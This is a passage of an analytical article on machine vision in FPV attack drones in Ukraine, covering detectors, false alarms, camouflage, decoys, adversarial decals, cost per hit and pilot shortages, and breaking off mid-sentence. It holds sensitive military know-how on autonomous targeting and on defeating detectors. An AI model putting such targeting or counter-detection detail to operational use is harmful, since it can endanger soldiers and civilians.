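More advanced systems use a detector, a neural network trained on labeled pictures of objects such as trucks, tanks or people. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the object's class and a confidence score. Developers set a minimum score, and the drone ignores any result below it. Raising the minimum reduces false alarms but makes the drone miss more real targets. A detector can find the truck again when it leaves the shade, because it recognizes trucks rather than matching particular pixels.

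A detector can help a drone track a target that the pilot has marked, or it can find the target, as autonomous target selection requires. The Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, carries a detector. In March 2026 Ukraine's Khartiia unit described how the drone's software picks out a target of a known kind and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

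Detectors are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. A network learns whatever separates the labeled examples, which may include the background. If most of the tanks in its training pictures stand on bare winter fields, it may do badly in June, when leaves hide half of each tank and the background is green. Snow can cause the same problem for a network trained on summer pictures.

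### The camera and the computer

Most FPV drones have low-resolution cameras. Suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view. At 500 meters, the picture shows an area 1,000 meters wide, so each pixel spans about 1.6 meters and a 7-meter tank is four or five pixels long. At 100 meters, the tank is about 22 pixels long, but a soldier half a meter across is still less than two pixels wide. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers those last 100 meters in under four seconds.

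The pilot of an FPV drone uses the same camera that software would, and often sees a worse picture because radio interference adds static to the video on its way to the ground. But the pilot usually knows what to look for before the drone arrives, because a reconnaissance crew with a better camera has already found the target. Software that searches alone has to recognize the target from the FPV drone's picture.

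A cheap drone can't carry a powerful computer. It also can't rely on a data center, as ChatGPT does, because it needs autonomy most when it has lost its connection. Around the beginning of 2025, Ukrainian developers were using hobbyist computer boards that cost about $100, while Russia's Lancet strike drone carried more powerful American processors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, a summary of an article by the technology writer David Hambling. A small board can run a small neural network quickly or a large one slowly. If the board processes five frames per second, a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour moves more than 5 meters between frames.

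The Lancet's history suggests that better hardware and more development help. Its target-lock function had problems at first, but Hambling judged that they now seemed to be solved and that Russian crews used it in about a third of attacks.

### From 20 to 80 percent

Yaroslav Azhnyuk heads The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a vision module costing roughly $70. In the autumn of 2025 he told the Kyiv Independent that the module had raised the share of one brigade's drones that hit their final target from 20 to 80 percent, though he called the results preliminary. He said one of the biggest improvements was that the module recognized a target as it passed through shade or a tree line, where a lock on a set of pixels tends to fail.

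The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon unit, who goes by "Michael", had been much less impressed with drones of this kind. His unit had tested the technology "a couple of times", with results he called "quite inconclusive", according to Euromaidan Press. The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, and summer conditions made this especially difficult. Developers were already advertising hit rates of 80 percent, but Michael said a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could do as well.

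His remarks date from around the beginning of 2025, so they don't cover the results that Azhnyuk reported months later. Michael may also have tested another company's product. Azhnyuk says his company has worked on the weakness Michael described, a lock that needs strong contrast, so some of the disagreement may reflect progress made between the two accounts.

Neither man gave the number of flights. If the brigade had launched only 20 drones with the module and 16 had hit, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. Even 58 percent is far above 20 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Selection is a more likely explanation, since a brigade trying out a new module might give it to its best pilots, or use it against vehicles on roads and keep the plain drones for dugouts.

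The two men may also have counted different flights. Hambling reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached the target. Michael's 80 percent hit rate for skilled pilots is hard to reconcile with such losses unless he was leaving out the jammed flights. If a brigade launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 50, at least 30 of those 50 must still hit for the brigade to score 80 hits, even if all the others hit. Terminal guidance could achieve this only if most of the jammed drones lost their link after the pilot had marked a target. That is possible, since links fail mostly near the target, but few drones could then miss for other reasons.

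Both claims could therefore be roughly right. A module that helps some drones hit their targets despite jamming and corrects an average pilot's mistakes could greatly raise a brigade's hit rate, yet barely help an expert with a clear video feed. It would also be less help to a crew flying a fiber-optic drone, because jamming can't cut its link. Michael himself thought the technology could be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads, where the target moves quickly but stands out from its surroundings.

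Statements from 2026 show that the technology has spread, but they provide little evidence of how often it works. In July a Russian drone operator with the call sign Poet described marking a target near the end of the flight and letting the drone finish the attack after it lost its signal, but he gave no hit rate (Vesti, *Оператор БПЛА "Востока" рассказал, как ИИ помогает дронам атаковать цели*, 2026). In August Yunus-bek Yevkurov, a Russian deputy defense minister, said that Russian troops were using more and more FPV drones with elements of AI (RIA Novosti, *ВС России наращивают применение FPV-дронов с элементами ИИ, заявил Евкуров*, 2026). Increasing use is only indirect evidence of how often the drones hit their targets. Researchers published measurements with a stated method in 2026, but they tested detectors on images rather than drones in combat.

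### What a person infers

A pilot can sometimes find a vehicle that doesn't appear in the picture. Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone development center, gave an example in RIA Novosti's *Эксперт объяснил, почему ИИ пока уступает оператору дрона в поиске целей* (November 2026). A tank has turned and driven into a tree line, and only its tracks are visible from above. A pilot understands where the tracks lead, flies the drone down among the trees and finds the tank. Software that recognizes tanks can't detect this one until some part of it is in view.

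In Kuzyakin's other example, a person who sees that a bridge is too weak to carry a tank won't waste time searching the far side. From 100 meters up, he said, the ground looks like an online map, and the pilot needs logic and experience to decide where to fly.

People use many other clues like this. A mound whose shadow has a straight edge may be a vehicle under a net, and a bush that wasn't there yesterday deserves a closer look. Recognizing these clues requires knowing how an army behaves and what the place looked like before, which a network trained on pictures of tanks could not have learned.

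There is some evidence that machine vision can recognize hidden targets. In August 2026 a Russian Telegram channel discussed footage of a strike on a Ukrainian armored vehicle that carried a rocket launcher and stood under tree crowns. According to Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026), the channel said that machine vision no longer needs a full outline because it can combine fragments of the vehicle's shape with movement and changes between frames. The channel concluded that hiding in a forest no longer works against such drones. One video of a successful strike can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show any vehicles the software missed. The case also doesn't contradict Kuzyakin's example, in which no part of the tank is visible on camera until the pilot flies lower.

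Kuzyakin went further and said that the word "think" doesn't apply to AI, and that no AI would match a person at these tasks on the front line in the near future. These claims are much less convincing. Large models that take in pictures and text can already describe a scene and draw conclusions from it, and following tracks to a tree line isn't obviously beyond them. The difficulty is running such a model on a computer that fits in a cheap drone, or keeping the drone connected to a bigger computer elsewhere. Kuzyakin's argument is strong against the small detectors that FPV drones carry now, but it doesn't show that software can never make these inferences.

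### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

A drone that searches for its own targets has to look at a great many things that aren't targets. Suppose its software examines 10,000 objects, including bushes, sheds, wrecks and parked cars, and only 20 of them are real targets. The detector catches 90 percent of the targets and makes a mistake on 1 percent of everything else:

true alarms = 20 × 0.90 = 18

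false alarms = 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The detector classifies 99 percent of the objects correctly, but only 18 of its 118 alarms, or 15 percent, are real. If the drone attacked the first object that set off an alarm, it would probably hit a shed instead of a target. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, because the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more targets. If it then catches 60 percent of the 20 targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the non-targets, it raises 12 true alarms and 10 false ones. A little over half of the alarms are now real, but the drone misses 8 targets.

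Even the original detector is useful if a person checks its alarms. At five seconds per picture, an analyst could check all 118 in about ten minutes, which is far easier than looking through 10,000 objects. This is a good reason to use software to prompt a human crew, even when it is too unreliable to attack alone. But the drone needs a working link to send the pictures, and when jamming breaks the link, the analyst can't catch the detector's mistakes.

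Terminal guidance avoids most of the base-rate problem because the pilot has already searched the area and marked one object, so the software only has to track it. The problem is also smaller where targets are common. Suppose 60 of 100 vehicles on a supply road far behind the front are military. With the original error rates, the detector would raise on average 54 true alarms and less than one false alarm.

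That calculation overstates the detector's accuracy, however, because it assumes that civilian trucks are as easy to reject as bushes. If the software mistakes 20 percent of the 40 civilian vehicles for military ones, it adds 8 false alarms to the 54 true ones, and about one attack in eight would hit a civilian vehicle.

### Telling people apart

The mistakes can be worse when the target is a person. In 2025 Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a human but not much more. It could not reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blamed the training data, because most of the footage Ukrainian drones had collected came from cheap analog cameras.

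By September 2026, part of this had apparently changed. According to RT's *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (2026), Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, said that Russian systems could recognize a soldier by the presence of a weapon and that Ukraine did not yet use this technology on a large scale. RT is a Russian state outlet with a strong motive to publicize a Ukrainian official's praise for Russian drones, but Beskrestnov had little reason to flatter the enemy.

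Looking for a weapon is a sensible shortcut, but it doesn't reveal which army a person belongs to, and it can miss soldiers or mistake civilians for them. A soldier's body may hide the rifle, and at the resolution in the earlier example, a rifle barrel is much thinner than one pixel. The software could also mistake a civilian's spade for a rifle. Beskrestnov didn't give an error rate, so his statement shows that Russia has fielded such software, but not that it works reliably. Russian drones that choose their own targets have killed civilians, as when one struck a filling station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

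Human pilots also misidentify people, and some attack civilians on purpose, so removing the pilot doesn't always make things worse for people on the ground. But a pilot who is trying to tell civilians from soldiers can watch someone for a while. A person who walks to a well and back with a bucket is probably not a soldier, even if the picture is too poor to show what the person is wearing.

### Testing detectors on unfamiliar images

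In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues tested whether ready-made detectors can find military targets without military training data. Their consortium, which includes European research institutes and arms companies, filmed vehicles and people at sites in France and Norway. The test set has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, and trees or rain hide some of the objects. Only the consortium has the footage, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. One of the detectors was YOLOv8. According to the Kyiv Independent, much of Ukraine's machine vision relies on free software such as YOLOv8.

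The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes more accurately. The best detector scored almost 30 percent, although it only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle". Larger networks did better than smaller ones, which is a disadvantage for drones with small computers. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved the results for views from the air, but all the detectors still performed poorly on small objects seen from above. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

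A detector's score depends partly on how closely its box fits the object, so a score of 30 percent doesn't mean that it finds 30 percent of the vehicles. A close fit matters little to a drone that only has to fly into the object. The detectors tested also had no training on military data, which any serious drone maker would provide. The result shows how much such a maker has to add to the free software.

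*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model had to sort the vehicles into types such as trucks and self-propelled guns. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third. The paper attributes the difference to video quality. The task was easier than a drone's because the researchers had already cut out the vehicles, so the model didn't have to find them.

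Stein, Eker and colleagues measured the effect of camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The researchers also tried adding altered pictures to the training set, some with black bars across the vehicle and others with realistic camouflage added by an image generator.

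| Test photographs | Plain training pictures | With black bars added | With generated camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral cover | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

Foliage and netting reduced detection the most, probably because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multispectral covers change the surface but leave the shape largely visible. Branches are free, so an army can hinder a detector without special materials.

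The experiment doesn't show how much harder camouflage makes an aerial search. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see, and the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. An FPV drone doesn't need to identify the model of tank it is attacking, so the drop overstates the problem in that respect. But a drone also has to detect the vehicle from far away, which the photographs hardly tested.

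Researchers have also looked for patterns that confuse a network without hiding the vehicle from people, with mixed results in physical tests. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera designed printed decals for vehicle roofs. In simulation, the pattern's success rate against object detectors was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of a control decal of the same size. Most of the effect came from having any object on the roof. The decals worked better against models that label every pixel, but a physical test detected no effect. That test could only rule out success rates above about 13 percent, and the simulation had predicted 12 percent, so it did not settle whether the decals work.

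*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a better result for the side that is hiding. In a test with model vehicles 18 centimeters long, camouflage patterns lowered the detector's confidence below the threshold for reporting a vehicle. But the researchers had too few images to calculate an accuracy score, and they tested the models on a table, without mud, wind or a drone camera a few hundred meters away. For now, branches and nets seem to be more dependable protection.

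### Decoys

Armies disguise real targets with camouflage, and they also set out decoys that look like targets. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported in November that China was supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to lure Ukrainian drones. That month Russian forces also placed mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory, to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+ thought the mannequins were probably meant to deceive drones that find and attack targets by themselves, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). The analysts inferred this from photographs and videos, and the mannequins might equally be meant to fool people.

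Armies use decoys against human crews too. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that in December 2026 Ukrainian drone operators came across dummy launchers that Russian forces had left in plain view near real ones, which they had hidden much better. A crew that finds a dummy may attack it and leave, or at least stop searching that stretch of woods.

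A human crew with time to spare has more ways to spot a decoy. It can notice that a mannequin hasn't moved since morning, or that no tracks lead to an inflatable tank. A detector that judges each picture separately can use only the object's appearance, which is the easy part to fake, especially when the camera has low resolution. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that weapons with automatic recognition increase the need for "good enough" decoys of medium quality.

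In the base-rate example, decoys could make even a much better detector far less reliable. Suppose the detector still catches 18 of the 20 targets but mistakes only 0.1 percent of ordinary objects for targets. It raises about 10 false alarms, so 64 percent of its alarms are real. If the enemy adds 40 decoys that set it off as often as real targets do, they cause 36 more false alarms, and the share of real ones falls to 28 percent. Making the detector better at ruling out bushes and sheds would then hardly help, because decoys cause most of the false alarms.

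Nobody has shown that decoys have this effect on automated drones in combat. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Édouard Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, calls the effect on automated classifiers his proposal rather than an observed result. He also expects a decoy to work best the first time the enemy's software encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples of that decoy will label it as fake.

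A network that learns to reject decoys may also miss real targets. If it learns that a motionless figure beside a road is probably a mannequin, it may ignore a soldier who sits still. The decoys can then help the defender even after the attacker has learned about them.

### Combat footage and retraining

Supporters of autonomy can reply that most of these failures come from missing examples, and that the war produces more examples every day. In June 2026 the company Enabled Intelligence announced plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of combat footage from Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). The footage presumably includes the smoke, mud and burned-out vehicles that ordinary image collections lack.

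The footage is of limited use until someone labels it, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years just to watch it once. Software can do much of the labeling, but it is likely to make mistakes on the same hard-to-see objects the new network is supposed to learn to recognize. Recordings made at the pilot's end may also contain radio static that is absent from the video a computer on board the drone receives.

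Strike videos show targets that somebody has already found. The footage may also include a vehicle hidden so well that every crew flew past it, but nobody knows to label it. A network trained on these labels can learn to find what pilots find, perhaps faster, but it gets few examples of what they miss. Footage of a position from before and after its discovery would help, because analysts could go back and mark the vehicle in the earlier frames.

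The camouflage experiment supports the case for retraining, even when real examples are scarce. By adding generated pictures to the training data, Stein and colleagues recovered 13 of the 30 points that the detector had lost, without training it on any photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

But the method failed for multispectral covers. The image generator had apparently been trained on too few examples to draw them convincingly, and its pictures lowered the detector's score from 75.4 to 70.9. The researchers then adjusted the generator with 14 pairs of images showing vehicles with and without these covers, and the score rose to 76.5. It reached 79.8 when generated pictures made up half of the training set, but at that proportion the detector did worse on camouflage overall. An army could therefore adapt its software to a new kind of cover with very few photographs, but somebody would first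 have to recognize a vehicle under the cover and photograph it.

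## The cost of each successful strike

An FPV drone normally flies only once, whether it hits or not. To compare a cheap drone with a more capable one, an army therefore has to count the price of the drones that miss:

cost per hit = (unit price + cost of crew time per flight) ÷ hit rate

The hit rate is the share of launched drones that strike the intended target. At a hit rate of 20 percent, a crew needs five flights per hit on average, and each flight uses up a drone and some of the crew's time.

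Suppose, for illustration, that such a drone costs $500 and hits its target on 20 percent of flights. Each hit then costs $2,500, ignoring crew time. A $70 vision module that steers the last part of the flight raises the drone's price to $570, so it lowers the cost per hit if the hit rate rises above 22.8 percent. An autonomous drone that costs $8,000 would cost $8,000 per hit even if it never missed. It would be cheaper per hit only if the $500 drone hit on less than 6.25 percent of flights, or one in 16.

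### Prices in 2025 and 2026

These example prices are close to real ones. A radio FPV drone cost as little as $350 in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). The $500 figure comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) by Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who volunteered in a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. He found that adding night vision doubled the price of a drone, and that adding 10 kilometers of fiber-optic cable about doubled it too. By May 2026, the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from around $300 to around $2,500.

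The Hornet, which can find and attack targets with little help from its operator, costs about $5,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* cites an estimate of $5,000 to $12,000, depending on the configuration. Both figures are well below the price of Russia's Lancet X-51, which has a similar range and warhead and costs about $68,000. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) assumes a cost of €35,000, or about $41,000, for a Western loitering munition, a drone built as a weapon that can circle while its operator looks for a target.

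| Drone | Price | Hit rate needed for $2,500 per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Radio FPV drone, lower price | $350 | 14% |
| Radio FPV drone, higher price | $500 | 20% |
| $500 drone with a vision module | $570 | 22.8% |
| FPV drone with night vision or 10 km of cable | about $1,000 | 40% |
| FPV drone with 50 km of cable, May 2026 | about $2,850 | Over 100% |
| Hornet | $5,000 to $12,000 | Over 100% |
| Western loitering munition | about $41,000 | Over 100% |
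| Lancet X-51 | about $68,000 | Over 100% |

The $2,850 drone is the cheapest FPV drone plus a spool of cable at the new price. A pilot flies it all the way, so high prices are a drawback of some piloted drones too. Armies still buy long cables and Hornets because ordinary radio FPV drones can't reach a truck 40 kilometers away, no matter how many are launched.

The value of the target also matters. Chiu (2026) reported in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* that a $400 FPV drone destroyed a $19 million Russian Mi-28 helicopter in July 2026. At those prices, a drone would be worth launching even with a one in 40,000 chance of success.

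If a crew has time for only one attempt, it should compare the extra chance of a hit with the extra price. Suppose the $8,000 drone hits 80 percent of the time and the $500 drone 20 percent. The better drone costs $7,500 more and raises the chance of a hit by 60 percentage points. The extra price is worth paying if the target is worth more than $12,500, as most military vehicles are.

A drone that doesn't need its radio link is worth more against a jammed target than average hit rates suggest. For $8,000, an army could instead buy 16 cheap drones, and if each had an independent 20 percent chance of hitting, at least one would hit 97 percent of the time. But the chances are often not independent, because one jammer beside the target can stop all 16. Jajcay found that FPV operations became effectively impossible while jammers were on.

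### What counts as a failure

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's flights. In 43 percent of them, the drone hit the right target and exploded. In about 10 percent more, it hit the target but the warhead didn't go off, so the hit rate was about 53 percent. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning caused about 3 percent to fail, and interference from other drones caused at least another 3 percent to fail. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 10 percent or so would have run out of battery, hit trees or power lines, or missed.

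He also gives a success rate of 20 to 30 percent for all the missions his commanders requested, including those the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. This lower rate measures how often a request led to a hit, but it doesn't fit the cost formula, because a declined mission doesn't use up a drone. At $500 per drone and a 43 percent success rate, each hit in which the drone exploded cost the team about $1,160. The real cost was probably somewhat higher, because a quarter of the drones had faults that kept them from taking off. It would have been about $1,550 if every faulty drone had been a total loss, but the team could repair some and strip others for parts.

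*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites a much bleaker figure from a March 2026 *New York Times* article by Andrew Kramer. By this account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the signal or the target is out of range. At $500 per drone, each hit would then cost $5,000, as much as a Hornet at the low end of its price range.

The gap between one success in ten and Jajcay's 43 percent probably comes partly from how attacks are counted. Crews seldom launch a drone at a target they know it can't reach, so the nine failures in ten may include attacks that crews wanted to make but didn't. Jamming may also have become worse in the intervening year. The one-in-ten figure doesn't apply to fiber-optic drones. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* relays a separate estimate from RUSI, a British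 defense institute, that about 10 percent of long-range drones get through when they attack well-defended sites, where the main obstacle is air defense.

Hitting a target is also easier than destroying it. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), an analysis by a Polish research institute, says that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent two years later, but that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes still fail to destroy their targets. Both can be true if about 30 to 60 percent of hits destroy the target. Armor explains some of the difference. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* reports, from Ukrainian special operators' data, that it takes an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones to knock out one of Russia's heavily modified armored vehicles. At $500 each, those drones cost $5,000 to $7,500 per vehicle.

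The 20 percent hit rate in the example is consistent with a rough estimate from national totals. KSE Institute (2025), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian forces engaged 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month with FPV drones. OSW expected Ukraine to build more than 2 million of these drones that year, or about 170,000 a month. If the army used all of them and every engagement was a hit, about 18 to 27 percent of the drones hit something. The estimate is rough because some drones never fly, others go into stock, and an engagement may not mean a hit.

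Ukraine's drone forces put the average cost of damaging one target at $850, according to KSE Institute. This average seems to cover every kind of drone, including bombers that drop their munitions and fly home. A dropped munition costs less than $100, and the army can spread the price of the bomber over many flights. The $850 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a successful FPV strike, but it suggests that an expensive computer is easier to justify on an aircraft that comes back.

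### What a $70 module has to achieve

Jajcay's figures make it possible to estimate how often a cheap vision module must work to justify its price. Of every 100 flights, 43 ended in a successful hit and 37 failed because jamming or interference broke the radio link. A $70 module raises the price of a $500 drone by 14 percent, so successful hits must also rise by 14 percent, from 43 to 49, to keep the cost of each hit the same. Because almost one in five of the warheads that reached a target failed to explode, the module would have to bring between seven and eight extra drones to their targets, or one in five of those lost to jamming and interference.

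This requirement seems modest, since radio links tend to fail close to the target, by which point the pilot may already have marked it. But even a module that saved all 37 drones would have raised the success rate to only about 73 percent, because guidance software can't fix a bad battery or a faulty fuze.

The full cost of a module may well exceed $70, because the drone may need a better camera and someone has to fit and test the module. Even if the total were $250, a drone that had hit 20 percent of the time would only need to hit 30 percent of the time to keep the cost of each successful strike the same. Makers claim far higher hit rates, though soldiers dispute their figures.

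The national budget can't be the obstacle either. OSW reports that Ukraine set aside about $18.5 billion in its 2025 state budget for drones made in the country. Fitting a $70 module to 2 million FPV drones would cost $140 million, less than 1 percent of that amount.

Price therefore explains why armies don't send $8,000 drones after targets that a $500 drone can reach, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out a $70 module. Few units had the choice in 2024, but one that could get modules and still preferred plain drones must have doubted that the module would save even one lost drone in five, or found that it had other drawbacks, such as extra time before launch or one more part that can break.

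### The case for the mortar

Jajcay goes further and concludes from his six months that a mortar could have done most of his team's work for less. A mortar shell costs under $100. A good mortar crew can put shells on a target within five minutes of a request, while his team needed about 15 minutes in the best conditions. Mortars also work in the dark, in fog and under jamming.

Most of the team's flights were against targets that a mortar or a dropped munition had already hit. Fewer than one in ten missions ended in a successful strike that only an FPV drone could have made. If the share were 5 percent, and the other flights had achieved nothing of value, each such strike would have cost $10,000. That figure overstates the cost, because a second strike can kill a crew or finish off a damaged vehicle. But it shows how commanders can waste a cheap weapon, and he points out that they weren't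 paying for the drones themselves.

In an article for CEPA, he calculates that at night, when a drone needs a $1,000 night-vision version, a mortar can miss nine times before it costs as much as one drone flight. This comparison favors the drone because it uses the cost of a flight rather than the cost of a hit. If the night-vision drone also succeeded 43 percent of the time, each success would cost about $2,300, and the mortar could miss 22 times before its one hit for the same money.

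One reply is that cheap shells don't help an army that can't get enough of them. In 2022 Russia fired 40,000 to 60,000 artillery rounds a day while Ukraine could fire only 5,000 to 7,000, according to KSE Institute. Jajcay himself writes for CEPA that drones became so common in Ukraine because of this shortage, not because they were the best weapon. He also concedes that mortars have trouble hitting moving vehicles and men inside bunkers. A mortar might miss a motorcycle at full speed a hundred times, so the low price of each shell would not make a successful strike cheap.

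The danger to the crew also matters. A mortar has to be within a few kilometers of its target, and OSW reports that by late 2025 drones had forced both armies to pull tanks and artillery several kilometers back. An FPV pilot can work from a cellar 10 kilometers away. Jajcay's team never used this longer range to hit anything a mortar couldn't reach, but his article covers only one team, which flew radio drones before fiber-optic ones were common.

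Other writers share his doubts, at least for armies with other weapons. An article in Small Wars Journal calls drones a stopgap for many smaller countries that lack money, soldiers or better equipment. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues against relying heavily on massed drones, partly because Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite its skill with them. Those losses were always weak evidence against drones, since nobody knows how much ground Ukraine would have lost without them. By May 2026 Russian advances had also largely stalled, and the Kyiv Independent gave Ukrainian drones much of the credit.

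For the few missions that do need precision, Jajcay would rather pay for a better drone, such as the American Switchblade. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* estimates the cost for a hypothetical brigade that has to knock out 450 armored vehicles belonging to a strong enemy. In a bad but plausible case, 14 percent of FPV drones and 44 percent of loitering munitions succeed. The brigade would need about 3,200 FPV drones for €3.2 million, or about 1,000 loitering munitions for €35.8 million.

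The success rates are informed guesses, and the totals leave out transport and crews. The study argues that marines on a remote island might still choose the expensive weapon, because they would have to carry every drone with them and might not be resupplied. Ukraine has less reason to choose it because it can bring new drones to the front by road.

### The price of a pilot

The loitering munitions in that comparison cost €32.6 million more but save about 2,200 flights. The brigade would break even only if crew time and all the other costs of a flight came to nearly €15,000. In the simpler example, an $8,000 drone that hits 80 percent of the time matches a $500 drone that hits 20 percent only if crew time is worth $2,000 per flight. Armies pay their pilots far less than that for 15 minutes' work.

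Training adds to the cost of a flight. The standard Ukrainian course lasted about five weeks when Jajcay served, and its graduates still needed practice at the front. Most of the pilots he met had skipped the course and learned on the job. Becoming highly proficient can take months, and even experienced pilots often hit trees. FPV drones are hard to fly because they descend from racing drones, which are agile but unstable and can't really hover.

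An army has to spread the cost of training a pilot over the flights that pilot makes before being killed, wounded or moved elsewhere. If training costs $20,000 and the average pilot makes 1,000 flights, it adds $20 to the cost of each flight. If losses mount and the average pilot lasts only 200 flights, it adds $100 per flight, or $500 per hit at a 20 percent hit rate. Heavy losses therefore make a $70 guidance module an even better buy, but they still don't justify an $8,000 drone on price alone.

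A shortage of trained pilots is a stronger argument for autonomy than cost, because an army can't hire more of them at short notice. If it has more drones than its pilots can fly, the number of hits each crew can achieve should matter more than the cost of each hit. At 15 minutes per flight, raising a crew's hit rate from 20 to 80 percent cuts the average time per hit from 75 minutes to about 19.

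In the autumn of 2025, drones seem to have been scarcer than pilots in Ukraine. OSW estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. Deliveries have since risen several-fold, so the shortage has probably shifted toward pilots. By the spring of 2026, Russia was having trouble finding pilots too. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that a four-month campaign to recruit students for Russia's drone forces had reached only 16 percent of its target. Putiata is not a neutral source, but educated young Russians plausibly feared ending up in the assault infantry.

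Ukraine has the greater need to save labor, since Russia has about three times its manpower by the usual estimate. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2025 that Ukrainian developers hope software will free up pilots. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the $70 module, hopes full autonomy will one day multiply the country's FPV forces a hundredfold.

The module saves little labor on each flight, because it takes over only the last few seconds of a 15-minute job. It saves labor mainly by reducing the need for repeat flights, and perhaps by making a beginner good enough to send out. A drone that needed no pilot would still need people to carry, arm and launch it. The Australian Army Research Centre argues that drones in Ukraine have expanded the human role in war by creating new jobs for specialists such as FPV pilots, electronic warfare teams and imagery analysts.

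Saving a lot of labor requires autonomous target selection, which lets one person send out many drones at once. Suppose a soldier can launch ten such drones in the time a pilot needs for one flight, and only 10 percent of them hit. The soldier averages one hit, while the pilot averages 0.2. If each autonomous drone costs $1,000, a hit costs $10,000, four times as much as with a $500 piloted drone. A commander with enough pilots would refuse to pay that much more, but one who had drones in storage and nobody to fly them might accept the higher price.

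## Repairing and changing drones at the front

A drone's hit rate holds only until the enemy adapts. A unit may find a radio frequency that Russian troops aren't jamming, and for a few weeks most of its drones get through. Then the Russians identify the frequency and jam it, so the unit has to change the frequency, the antenna, the camera or its tactics. The Russians then respond to that change too. The switch from radio to fiber-optic cable was an unusually large adaptation. Most are small enough for a technician near the front to make without the factory's help, if the drone's design allows it.

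### How long a configuration lasts

An officer responsible for drones in the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, told TWZ that everything from navigation to control systems can change in three months. Satellite navigation that works today may not work in a month, the officer said, and by then the enemy may be jamming every frequency the unit uses. The interview, *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, appears to date from the spring of 2026.

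These are one officer's impressions, not measurements. Other accounts give shorter or longer periods, probably because they describe different things. The analyst in the Typhoon unit was trying to predict which frequencies the Russians would jam the next day. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) divides the drone war up to June 2025 into three phases, averaging a little over a year each. Reconnaissance drones dominated the first phase, FPV drones, heavy multirotor bombers, and guided bombs the second, and fiber-optic drones the third. A frequency may therefore last days or weeks, a full set of equipment a few months, and a type of drone a year or more.

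A simple model shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose a drone works until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and is then useless until somebody fixes it:

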